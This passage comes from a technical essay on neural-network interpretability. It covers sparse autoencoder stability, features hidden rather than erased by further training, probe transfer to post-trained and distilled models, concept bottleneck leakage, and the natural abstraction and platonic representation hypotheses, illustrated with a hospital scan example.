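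The comparison is less decisive than the table suggests. The public dictionary was trained on other text, while the rest were trained on Wikipedia, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered its fidelity. Stability also depends on the number of active directions. In the two TopK rows, reducing that number from 50 to 20 more than doubled stability, because the limit on overlap rises from 1/99 to 1/39.

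The size of the new dictionaries is a bigger concern. Each had about 221,000 directions and was trained on 300,000 activation lists, or fewer than 1.4 lists per direction. Ghosh and colleagues' reference dictionaries with 16,000 directions were trained on 500 million lists, or about 30,000 per direction. A dictionary with nearly as many directions as training examples could nearly memorise them, so its fidelity means little unless it is equally high on activations it wasn't trained on.

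"Stability" is also a misleading name, because it doesn't measure whether two runs agree. The theorem guarantees a unique breakdown for a given dictionary, but it doesn't determine which dictionary to use. In the two-property example, if strengths can be negative, one possible dictionary consists of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another consists of the directions of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both have 100% fidelity and 100% stability, but only the first has a direction for *a*.

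Hu and colleagues found that more stable dictionaries are easier to interpret. For each dictionary and layer, they sampled ten directions, took up to ten inputs that activated each one, and measured the largest share that fitted a single description. Across 40 combinations of model, data and design, this share rose with stability (the rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly). But a test that uses only inputs that activate a direction can't detect absorption. The "starts with S" direction could get a perfect score despite not activating on "short", because the test would never include that word.

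### Finding a feature and detecting it

Peng, Movva and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are better for finding features than for detecting them. Their 2025 paper, cited by *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), is titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

The results on absorption and reruns support the distinction. The "starts with S" direction is an unreliable detector, but it is still a good clue that the model represents first letters. A researcher who had never considered first letters could look at the direction, collect labelled words and train a probe that also recognises "short", which the direction misses. Disagreement between runs also matters less here, because each run can supply clues that the others missed.

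The choice of training data may also depend on the purpose. Ghosh and colleagues compared a random sample of activations with one chosen to be as varied as possible. The random sample generally gave better reconstruction. Directions learned from the varied sample had better automatic explanations in 79% of comparisons, so that sample might suit someone searching for unfamiliar features.

In a small example of such a search, Hu and colleagues compared their directions with HowNet, a database in which experts have tagged words with simple units of meaning. For the tag "Malawi", two directions in Gemma-2-2B together matched all eight tagged entries and one the experts had left untagged, the kwacha, Malawi's currency. For "district", the directions matched 36 extra entries. Hu and colleagues judged 24 of these clearly correct, but the 36 also included "protease", an enzyme, so someone still has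 to check the matches. Because the search began with a human tag, it is better evidence that dictionaries can correct a known category than that they can reveal an unknown one.

Finding a feature in a dictionary is much more informative than failing to find one. If a dictionary for the hospital's network contains a direction that is active on pictures from one scanner, the hospital has learned something it might never have thought to ask about, and it can follow up with a probe and with swaps. The hospital learns very little if no such direction appears, because the scanner's influence could be in the reconstruction error, spread over a hundred directions with other labels, or in a direction that only the next run would have found.

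## Keeping chosen features through later training and by design

Suppose the hospital has tested its network properly, using a probe to read fractures from the activations and swaps to show that the diagnoses depend on them. Then the supplier trains the network further, perhaps to handle scans from a new machine, and the hospital installs the update. Developers routinely update networks this way, especially language models, which they first train to predict text and then train again to follow instructions (post-training). Whether the earlier test results still hold depends on how the new training affected the feature.

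### Four outcomes of further training

Suppose the network in the two-property example has a second output that copies *a* from layer one, which stores (3*b*, *a*). A developer also has a probe that reads *a* from the sign of the second number. Further training could do any of four things to *a*:

| Outcome | Layer one afterwards | Old probe for *a* | New probe for *a* | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
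| Erased | (3*b*, 0) | Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Weakened | (3*b*, 0.1*a*) | Works if there is little noise | Works if there is little noise | 0.1*a* |
| Moved | (−*a*, 3*b*) | Reads *b* instead | Works | 3*b* |
| Kept but no longer read | (3*b*, *a*) | Works | Works | 0 |

The second output is wrong in every row. It is wrong in the same way in the first and last rows, even though one network has lost *a* and the other still stores it perfectly. Fitting a new probe distinguishes the two networks. A correct output doesn't show that the old probe still works either, because the feature may have moved and the last step may have changed with it.

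### A silent output that hides a working feature

Developers who want a network to lose a feature may judge success by whether the feature still shows up in the network's output. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) tests whether this check is reliable, using an autoencoder small enough to trace every feature and much like the toy model of superposition described earlier. An encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, and a decoder is trained to restore them. Each feature is present a tenth of the time. Two of the features, A and B, share one axis and point in opposite directions.

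The researchers set these two directions themselves and kept the encoder frozen from the start. They first trained the decoder normally, then trained it further with a penalty on any output for B. Before the penalty, that output distinguished inputs with B from those without it with an AUROC of about 0.85. Afterwards, the average was 0.505, about the same as guessing. When they restored a single number, the bias on B's output, to its value before the penalty, the AUROC rose to 0.815, averaged over 100 networks.

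The output is ReLU(score + bias), so a very negative bias silences it without changing the score. In this illustration with invented numbers, the penalty has pushed the bias from 0 to −1.5:

| Input | Score for B | Output with bias −1.5 | Same, using the absolute value instead of ReLU | Output with bias 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| A alone | −0.8 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

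The absolute value also makes the silent output respond, but it responds most when B is missing. Someone who tested only inputs containing B would not notice. On those inputs in the real experiment, the absolute value reduced the squared error from 0.397 to 0.229, and restoring the bias reduced it to 0.223. On inputs without B, the error was 0.912 with the absolute value and 0.0014 with the restored bias. Tests of recovery therefore need to include inputs without the target, because any change that raises the output can look like recovery on inputs that contain it.

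Recovery was only partial. With a threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the repaired output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Some cases cannot be recovered because A and B cancel. For example, A at strength 0.3 gives the same hidden numbers as A at strength 0.6 plus B at strength 0.3.

The encoder was frozen, so the four hidden numbers could not change and unsurprisingly kept information about B. The useful finding is that the output showed no sign of this information. Even a very small output can be informative. In networks with a smooth function in place of ReLU, the penalty shrank B's output to about a twentieth of its size but left the AUROC at 0.851. Restoring the bias worked much less well in a deeper network whose middle layer could change, where the AUROC reached only 0.538. It also requires a saved copy of the old bias. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language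 models behave in the same way.

### How training on something else weakens a feature

When the encoder could change too, the penalty weakened B much more but did not erase it. The length of B's feature vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear probe's score on the hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe still scored 0.722, down from 0.931, but adding a little noise reduced its score to 0.502.

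The penalty on B turned out to be unnecessary for this. Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks whose output for B was already silent, unfroze the encoder and continued training in three ways:

| Further training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe | Flexible probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs, with B removed from the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
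| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

B doesn't help predict the other features, but it disturbs their outputs because all 16 features share four dimensions. Shrinking B's vector reduces that disturbance. If B never appears, it disturbs nothing, so training doesn't change its vector. The linear probe still got worse in that case because the other features' vectors changed.

Masip and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which several tasks arrive one after another. The new task's data doesn't change a feature that never occurs in it, although a penalty on large weights can still shrink that feature. A feature is at greater risk if it occurs in the new data but doesn't help with the new task, or if it now points to the opposite answer. For the hospital, further training on scans with many unlabelled fractures could therefore be worse than training on scans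 with no fractures.

They measure how cleanly a layer stores a feature by its allocated capacity:

capacity of feature *i* = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The dot denotes the dot product of two vectors, and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, whatever its length. If two vectors of length 1 are 45 degrees apart, each has a capacity of ⅔. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to ⅓ and the second's rises to 0.89. Fading therefore does the most harm to features that overlap with others.

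Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied this combination directly in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. They generated data from known features, trained networks on a series of tasks and mixed in some old examples to limit forgetting. In two versions, a layer of only nine or five numbers had to represent 50 features. They tracked the length of each feature's vector and its overlap with the others, and fitted an equation for how the length changed. Short vectors with heavy overlap shrank the most, but long ones largely kept their length even when they overlapped a lot, so superposition alone doesn't cause a feature to be lost.

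This is worrying for rare or complicated features, which networks often already represent weakly. But all the features in a given run were equally common, so the study did not test whether rare ones are affected more. It also measured vector lengths, not whether the network got more answers wrong.

Masip and colleagues found some evidence of fading in a more realistic network, a vision transformer trained on five pairs of photograph classes, one pair at a time. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for several versions of a network, giving each feature a separate direction in each version. To test whether the features had moved rather than faded, they rebuilt each pair's classifier from the features' new directions. Accuracy recovered for the first pair but only slightly for the others, which suggests that most of the loss came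 from fading. They call these results preliminary, and the crosscoder's features are only approximate.

### Reusing old probes and dictionaries

An auditor who has built a probe for one model would like to reuse it on its successors. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model: the developer's instruction-following version and a distilled model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

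The direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of requests, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

In the distilled Llama model, the feature's direction had turned by 35 degrees, which leaves cos 35°, or 82%, of the distance between the two classes along the old direction. A probe trained from scratch on the distilled model scored 0.930. If the turn were the only problem and both classes formed round clouds, the old probe should have scored about 0.886. It scored 0.897, possibly because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

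The probes' ranking of requests carried over to the distilled models better than their threshold for flagging them. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that merely sounded alarming, and this rose to 38–68% on the distilled models. On this second collection, they beat a text-only classifier by as little as 0.03. Some of what carried over may therefore have been sensitivity to alarming words, which is less useful than a stable representation of harm.

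Evidence is mixed on whether dictionaries trained on a base model work on its chat version. Tsatsos describes a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues, in which a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B recovered 98.85% of the chat version's loss, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version itself. The same approach reconstructed activations poorly for a smaller model, Gemma v1 2B. In 2026, Galichin and colleagues found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat models' activations 7–8% worse, and that their features were active in different patterns. A developer who reuses a dictionary should therefore recheck its labels, even if the reconstruction is good.

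Directions can move much further during a model's initial training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at seven points in the training of two small language models. They matched features between points by the text that activated them, and found about 50 in each model that persisted through most of training. After 1% of training, these features already responded to much the same text as at the end, but their directions were still almost as different from the final ones as random directions would be.

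In one test, the researchers put those early directions into the smaller model's final dictionary. This raised the model's loss by 0.96, slightly more than the 0.90 from removing the features. The researchers had chosen these features for responding to similar text over time, which makes their early stability less impressive. But the test shows that a feature can keep its meaning while its old direction becomes useless.

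### When the answers don't follow the representation

A probe that still works after an update shows that the feature is readable, but the model's later layers may no longer read it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The paper measured both probes and answers with *d*′, the gap between the average scores for the two kinds of text divided by the spread of the scores. Zero means chance performance, and a negative value means that the ranking is backwards.

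The probes' median *d*′ was 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper extracts and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' answers often scored near or below zero. With the same prompt, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change was −0.34. One Gemma model fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries.

Most of the base models had hardly used the information, so "no longer read" describes only some of these cases. The probes' success is also not very impressive, since classifiers that only counted words did about as well. Laubrock found more direct evidence that post-training changed how the models read the text, by copying activations between the versions of two models from before and after post-training. From the middle layers on, copying activations at the question that followed the text transferred the change, but copying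 activations at the text itself did not.

Post-training can also improve how well a model uses a feature. On negated statements, probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect the difference until after post-training.

A small amount of training can make a model's answers better or worse. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to one model's training data, its answers improved on the newspaper extracts and textbook summaries but were reversed on the chat messages. The cues that mark AI writing in news seem to mark human writing in chats. So the hospital needs to repeat the swaps after an update, even if its old probe still passes its tests.

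### Building the feature in

A developer could build a network that has to represent a chosen feature, instead of checking for the feature after every update. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. The developer lists some concepts, such as "fracture" and "fluid in the lung", and labels them in the training data. One layer has a separate component for each concept. The network is trained to predict each concept from its own component and the final answer from all the components. In principle, a radiologist can see why the network classified a scan as urgent, correct a concept it got wrong and get a revised answer.

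*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training in this design requires each component to carry its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information, a problem researchers call leakage.

Suppose the only concept is *a*, and its component stores *a* + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are each −1 or +1. The four possible values are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The sign always gives *a*, so the component passes every test of the concept, but the final step can still read *b* from the decimals. Correcting the concept can therefore also change *b*. To set a concept to "yes", the usual method inserts the 95th percentile of the values its component normally stores. Here that is 1.1, which sets both *a* and *b* to +1.

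Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage on five sets of images. They left some properties out of the list of concepts and calculated how much of the uncertainty about them the layer removed, beyond what the concepts already revealed. Their remedy adds a third term to the training objective, which penalises a component for differing from a value predicted from its concept alone. In the example, 0.9 and 1.1 would both have to move to the same number. The method also adds noise to the components, which hides small differences. These are the results with the strictest setting:

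| Images and task | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, with remedy | Task accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Task accuracy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, shapes of objects | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, shapes of objects | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of photograph | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB, species of bird | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
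| AwA2, kinds of animal | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows show that a designed layer's labels can badly misrepresent what it encodes. The listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so a network that relied only on them could not name the shape reliably. The ordinary bottleneck models named nearly every shape correctly, so shape information must have leaked through. They also encoded properties irrelevant to the task, such as view orientation in Shapes3D.

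Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against the remedy, because it came from information the layer was not supposed to carry. This is fair if the goal is to explain decisions in terms of the concepts. But a hospital would still lose correct diagnoses, and it might do better to add the missing concepts to the list.

The remedy also left nearly all the leakage in the ordinary photographs of CIFAR-10. The measure can miss leakage too. With the mildest setting on Shapes3D, it showed only 2.5%, yet the network still named every shape correctly. It was measuring the colours of the floor and walls, so it missed the information about shape that was still getting through.

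Because of leakage, correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model could increase its errors on some of the image sets. The remedy made corrections more reliable, except on AwA2, where leakage was already low and all the methods performed about equally.

### What a designed layer guarantees

A concept bottleneck guarantees each listed concept a known place in the network, where developers can measure how accurately it is represented. The network can still predict the concept incorrectly. Average concept accuracy was 96–98% on the bird and animal datasets but only about 85% on CIFAR-10, and it could be lower on data unlike the training data. The final step also may not rely on the concept. If *b* leaks into the component for *a* and the answer depends only on *b*, the final step can produce the answer without using *a*.

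The design also doesn't protect a concept from further training. If the supplier updates the hospital's network using only the final diagnoses, the training objective doesn't require the "fracture" component to keep representing fractures, so any of the four outcomes could follow. Keeping the concept term in the objective during every update should help, but somebody would have to label fractures in the new scans.

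## Whether networks come to share human concepts

Developers need labelled examples to build a concept into a network and to protect it through every update. Some researchers hope much of this work is unnecessary because a network that learns enough about the world will form many human concepts anyway. If they are right, a developer could expect a capable network to represent fractures or falsehoods without special training, and would only have to find those representations.

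### The argument for convergence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The world has compact summaries that are useful for many different predictions.
2. Efficient learners find those summaries.
3. Human concepts are largely summaries of this kind.
4. Trained networks will therefore contain many human concepts.

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he names the premises abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility.

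The usual example of such a summary is the temperature of a gas. A flask of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone who knows only the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules can predict the pressure. Collisions quickly scramble information about a single molecule's path, so that path makes no predictable difference to anything far away. For Wentworth, an abstraction of one part of the world keeps whatever is relevant to distant parts and drops the rest. His slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* argue that small summaries must often be enough for this, or science couldn't work the way it does. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a critical review of Wentworth's research, calls some version of this first premise uncontentious.

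They illustrate the second premise with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to track the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, which never affects the mouse in a way it could predict. An animal with other goals would ignore the hairs for the same reason. Since distant things affect each other through only a few channels, learners with different goals should end up with similar summaries.

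For the third premise, Wentworth points to how babies learn words. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he estimates that learning to recognise apples by brute force, with no prior idea of what counts as a concept, would take about 2 to the power of a million examples. Babies need one or two, so they must start with a short list of things a word could refer to. This is good evidence that people share such a list, but the list could come from either the human brain or the world. Chan and colleagues say that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about other kinds of mind.

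### Natural latents and the two halves of a coin's record

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given L, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L).
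- *Redundancy*: either part alone determines L, so L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and someone who already knows it can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

A biased coin makes the conditions easier to check. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two types of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone flips one of these coins 22 times and splits the results into two halves of 11. A first half with mostly heads makes a second half with mostly heads more likely, so the halves are not independent. But someone who already knows the coin's type can't predict the second half any better by seeing the first, so the type satisfies mediation exactly. Either half is also enough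 to identify the type almost perfectly. Guessing from the majority of 11 flips gives the wrong type only about 3 times in 10,000. With one flip in each half, the guess would be wrong one time in ten.

If the coin can have any bias from 0 to 1, a fact about it can meet one condition without meeting the other. A long record of flips is usually enough to tell whether the coin favours heads. But the two halves of the record aren't independent given this fact, because 95% heads in the first half still predicts more heads in the second than 60% would. They are independent given the exact bias, but even 1,000 flips are enough to estimate it only to within about 3 percentage points.

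Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. A mediator has to account for everything the parts have in common, which includes whatever both parts reveal. The proof allows for small errors. Their version of the coin example has two batches of 1,000 flips. One batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the majority in the other, so the theorem guarantees that the exact bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

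### What the translation theorem guarantees

The main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same observations. It assumes that

- they divide the observations into the same two parts,
- they make the same predictions about those parts, and
- each has a latent that satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

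The "if" follows from the previous theorem, since Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if", Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each accounts for everything the two share. His latent is therefore guaranteed to determine Alice's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers. In the coin example, Bob might have no concept of a coin's type and just remember the first 11 flips, but Alice could almost always work out the type from his record.

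The theorems could be useful to a hospital. Suppose a network sees one X-ray view of an arm and predicts a second view, with all the information passing through one layer. If the predicted probabilities are exactly right, that layer accounts for everything the two views have in common, so a fracture visible in both must be recoverable from the layer, even though nobody labelled it. The theorems don't guarantee this for a fracture visible in only one view. Nor do they guarantee it for a network that only sorts scans by urgency, because that network doesn't have to account for everything two views share.

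"Recoverable" here only means that a function that computes the feature exists. This guarantees that the feature is present, as *a* is in layer two of the two-property example, but not that it is readable. Chan and colleagues had made the related criticism that Wentworth's earlier results didn't address how a system encodes its abstractions. Wentworth accepted both this and their complaint that the theorems concerned infinite limits, while real abstractions involve finite systems.

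The newer theorem applies to finite systems and tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. But its conclusion can fail when the agents' predictions differ slightly, and a real network never predicts exactly what a person would. A natural latent may also not exist, because two parts have an exact one only if some quantity takes the same value in both and accounts for all the dependence between them.

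### Whether the best summary depends on the goal

Wentworth's essay *Public Static* begins by defining an abstraction relative to a set of questions. A street map, for example, keeps the information people need to plan a route but leaves out the potholes, which matter to a road repair crew. Wentworth sees a danger in this definition because anything would count as a map of anything else if one chose only the questions it could answer. He therefore requires an abstraction to answer all questions about things far away.

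That leaves less room for choice, but it doesn't settle how to classify a whale, which can belong to two overlapping natural categories. The AXRP interviewer raises whales as a possible problem because people once counted them as fish. Wentworth replies that a whale belongs with the fish for someone studying body shape and with the mammals for someone studying metabolism or genes.

This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the hypothesis's prediction. Chan and colleagues claim that most systems learn a subset of the abstractions on a fairly short list. One system might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, while neither tracks the motion of a particular atom. A developer, however, needs to know which abstractions a particular network has learned. A network that sorts scans by urgency could use only natural abstractions and still not represent the fracture.

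The list may not have separate items. A system could track a single mixture of the gear's speed and temperature, in any proportions, much as layer two mixes *a* and *b*. Chan and colleagues therefore note that the hypothesis also requires the abstractions in use to form a roughly discrete set.

They also object that the definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Wentworth thinks physics supplies a preferred division, because things interact directly only with what is nearby. But physicists can sensibly describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and those variables combine information from the whole cloud.

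### Concepts that rest on human history

A gas would have a temperature even if there were no people. It is harder to say this about the fairness of a hiring decision, which depends on norms that vary between societies and change over time. Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure about human values themselves, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. He also concedes that his framework doesn't yet cover mathematical concepts, such as groups in algebra, although he considers them clearly natural.

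A concept with a human origin can still be useful for prediction. Chan and colleagues think that cars are probably as natural an abstraction as trees. Similarly, once people argue about fairness and write laws about it, predicting what they will say next requires keeping track of what they call fair, so a language model has a strong reason to represent it. But people use "fair" to mean equal treatment, equal outcomes or rewards in proportion to effort, so a developer who has one of these in mind has to check which the model represents. A network trained only on scans has no reason to represent any of them.

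Language models are also a poor test of the broad hypothesis, because their training text already uses human categories. Finding the concept "apple" in a language model shows that it learned a distinction people had put in its data. The evidence would be stronger if a network formed the same concept from data that people had not described or selected.

### Evidence that networks converge with each other

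In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different networks are coming to represent data in the same way. They report that as vision models and language models grow, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar. They suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

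The measure compares nearest neighbours in a set of captioned photographs. For each photograph, it finds the ten others whose activations in the vision model are closest to its own, then does the same for the photograph's caption in the language model. If four of the ten neighbouring captions belong to the neighbouring photographs, the item scores 0.4, and the overall score is the average over all items. The two models can use completely different coordinates, since only the neighbours matter.

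The measure can miss a weak feature. In layer one of the two-property example, which stores (3*b*, *a*), the nearest neighbour of each input is the one with the same *b* and the opposite *a*. A layer that stores (3*b*, 0) has the same nearest neighbours, so the two layers get a perfect score of 1, although only layer one stores *a*.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists possible reasons for convergence. One is simplicity bias, which would lead different networks to the same simple solutions. Another is that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. The paper concludes only that some kind of convergence can sometimes be found between models trained for similar tasks.

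Some of the similarity does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities among inputs in one network matches the pattern in another. A perfect match scores 1. Trained models scored 0.612 with each other, but models with random weights scored 0.864. The paper infers that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture and that training makes models less alike. It proposes that language models converge on how they represent their inputs, but not on how they reason.

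The comparison shows that a CKA score of 0.612 is not, by itself, evidence that training led the models to the same concepts. Untrained models may match so well because they do little more than pass on similarities already in the input. Trained models could match less well overall and still share many learned features.

A high score also doesn't show what the networks agree about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to, and that the score depends on the test data as well as the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when someone sees a horse, but also when they see a cow on a dark night. The state might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "horse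 or cow in the dark", and correlations alone can't establish which. The paper argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a further account of what fixes a representation's content, perhaps based on how the network uses it in a task. It cites the technical challenge to the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) as a sign that the problem has practical consequences.

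Other comparisons between networks have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues cite work in which image networks developed similar circuits and learned to classify examples in a similar order. They also cite a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in which small networks trained on a problem from algebra learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of training examples.

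Networks with similar representations may still not share a human concept. Two networks trained on Waterbirds, for example, could be similar because both had learned to rely on the background.

### Good predictions without the expected concept

Wentworth accepts that a system could perform perfectly without natural abstractions. In the AXRP interview, he describes one that encrypts its input, works on what looks like noise and decrypts the result at the end, with no recognisable concepts in between. He expects real training to avoid such solutions because it favours strategies that still work when the data or the network's parameters change a little.

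The two networks described earlier that draw the same skull are a less contrived example. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call the representation in the conventionally trained network fractured, because separate parts of the network handle what one part could, such as the shape shared by the left and right halves of the skull. They also call it entangled, because features that should vary independently affect one another.

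This is evidence against the second premise, but it isn't very strong, because the conventional network had only one picture to copy, a skull. A summary is useful when many cases share it, so a network trained on thousands of different faces would gain much more from representing symmetry once.

A lack of variety is a less convincing explanation for the failure that Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in a large number of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. Newton's law of gravitation governed every orbit:

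force = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the model further to output forces. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to get the remaining forces right, but this one did not get them right. The formulas that best described its outputs looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

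The model could predict positions without the law because a planet's recent path gives a lot of information about where it will go next. Similarly, Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that a network will find the most general summary just because it predicts well.

The experiment's result doesn't contradict the translation theorem, which concerns quantities that vary. The law is the same in every simulated system, so it can't be what links a particular planet's earlier positions to its later ones. The size and shape of the orbit can link them, and the model may well represent both. A suitable probe might also recover the forces from the model's activations, since the experiment tested how the model extends a few examples, not everything its activations contain.

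### How far a network's confusions follow human categories

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a network's concepts with human ones by looking at which things it confuses. A network that has learned the concept "tree" should be more likely to mistake an oak for a maple than for a motorcycle.

They start with a hierarchy that people have already agreed on, in which, for example, oak and maple both come under "trees". For each picture, they take the probabilities the network gives to the specific classes and add them up within each broader category. They then measure how much the uncertainty falls:

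abstraction match = entropy over specific classes − entropy over broader categories

Suppose the network divides its probability 60%, 20% and 20% among three classes, which is 1.37 bits of uncertainty. The match depends on where those classes sit in the hierarchy:

| Classes (60%, 20%, 20%) | Broader categories | Uncertainty left | Abstraction match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, willow | Trees 100% | 0 bits | 1.37 bits |
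| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 0.97 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Elephant, mushroom, motorcycle | Three different categories | 1.37 bits | 0 bits |

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes and 20 broader categories. The network was right 67.7% of the time. It had learned some of the human categories well. On pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, its uncertainty fell by 74% when those classes were grouped as "people". But most of its mistakes involved more than one category. The network was confident about a single class or broader category in nearly half of its decisions, but these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, its guesses spanned at least four unrelated concepts.

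Some of the mismatches reflect the hierarchy as much as the network. Sharks and whales look alike in a picture 32 pixels wide, so a network that has only the picture can sensibly group them together. People also grouped them together when they called whales fish. CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into two categories only because each category must contain exactly five classes, and the network did not reproduce that arbitrary split. Boggust and colleagues suggest that a developer who needs the biological categories should use data that shows the relevant differences, while one who cares only about appearance could change the hierarchy.

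They also tested older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, on completing sentences about people's occupations. For one composer, a model got the broader category right but not the occupation, spreading its probability over "magician", "photographer" and other kinds of artist. Other confusions were less reasonable, such as those between lawyers and painters. A language researcher who examined the results suspected that these came from words that happened to occur together in the training data.

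The method infers a network's internal organisation from its outputs, so it can't show whether the network represents a category such as "people" in any one place. It also provides little information when a network is confident. A network that always gave full probability to the right class would have no confusions to compare with the human hierarchy, regardless of how it organised the classes internally.

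The human labels and categories that a network is compared against can also be wrong. Boggust and colleagues asked four medical coding experts to examine a widely used set of hospital records. The experts found that its diagnosis labels did not always follow the World Health Organization's classification, and that the classification itself had known faults, some of which the organisation has since addressed. A network trained on those records could match their labels perfectly without learning the categories its developers thought they were teaching it.

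## What the distinction means when features are not human-legible

A developer who compares a network's concepts with human ones starts from a human concept. But networks also rely on features that match no human concept, and nobody can write the labels that a probe for such a feature would need. The distinction between excluding a property and leaving it unspecified helps here, because a feature nobody understands may still carry something a developer cares about.

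### Degrees of legibility

People can understand a feature to a greater or lesser degree. At least four things matter, and a feature can have some of them without the others:

- A feature is *nameable* if people have a word or short description for it.
- It is *recognisable* if people can tell whether a new case has it.
- It is *checkable* if people can find out whether a claim about it is true without relying on the network in question.
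- It is *teachable* if people who can't yet recognise it can learn to.

An ordinary fracture has all four. "Will have a stroke within ten years" is easy to name and easy to check after ten years, but a radiologist can't simply see it in a scan.

Legibility also depends on the observer. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk on communication between people and machines, Kim (2023) gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, which means an attachment somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and grows slowly. English has no word for it, and Kim says outsiders would need to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it.

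### Image patterns that people don't perceive

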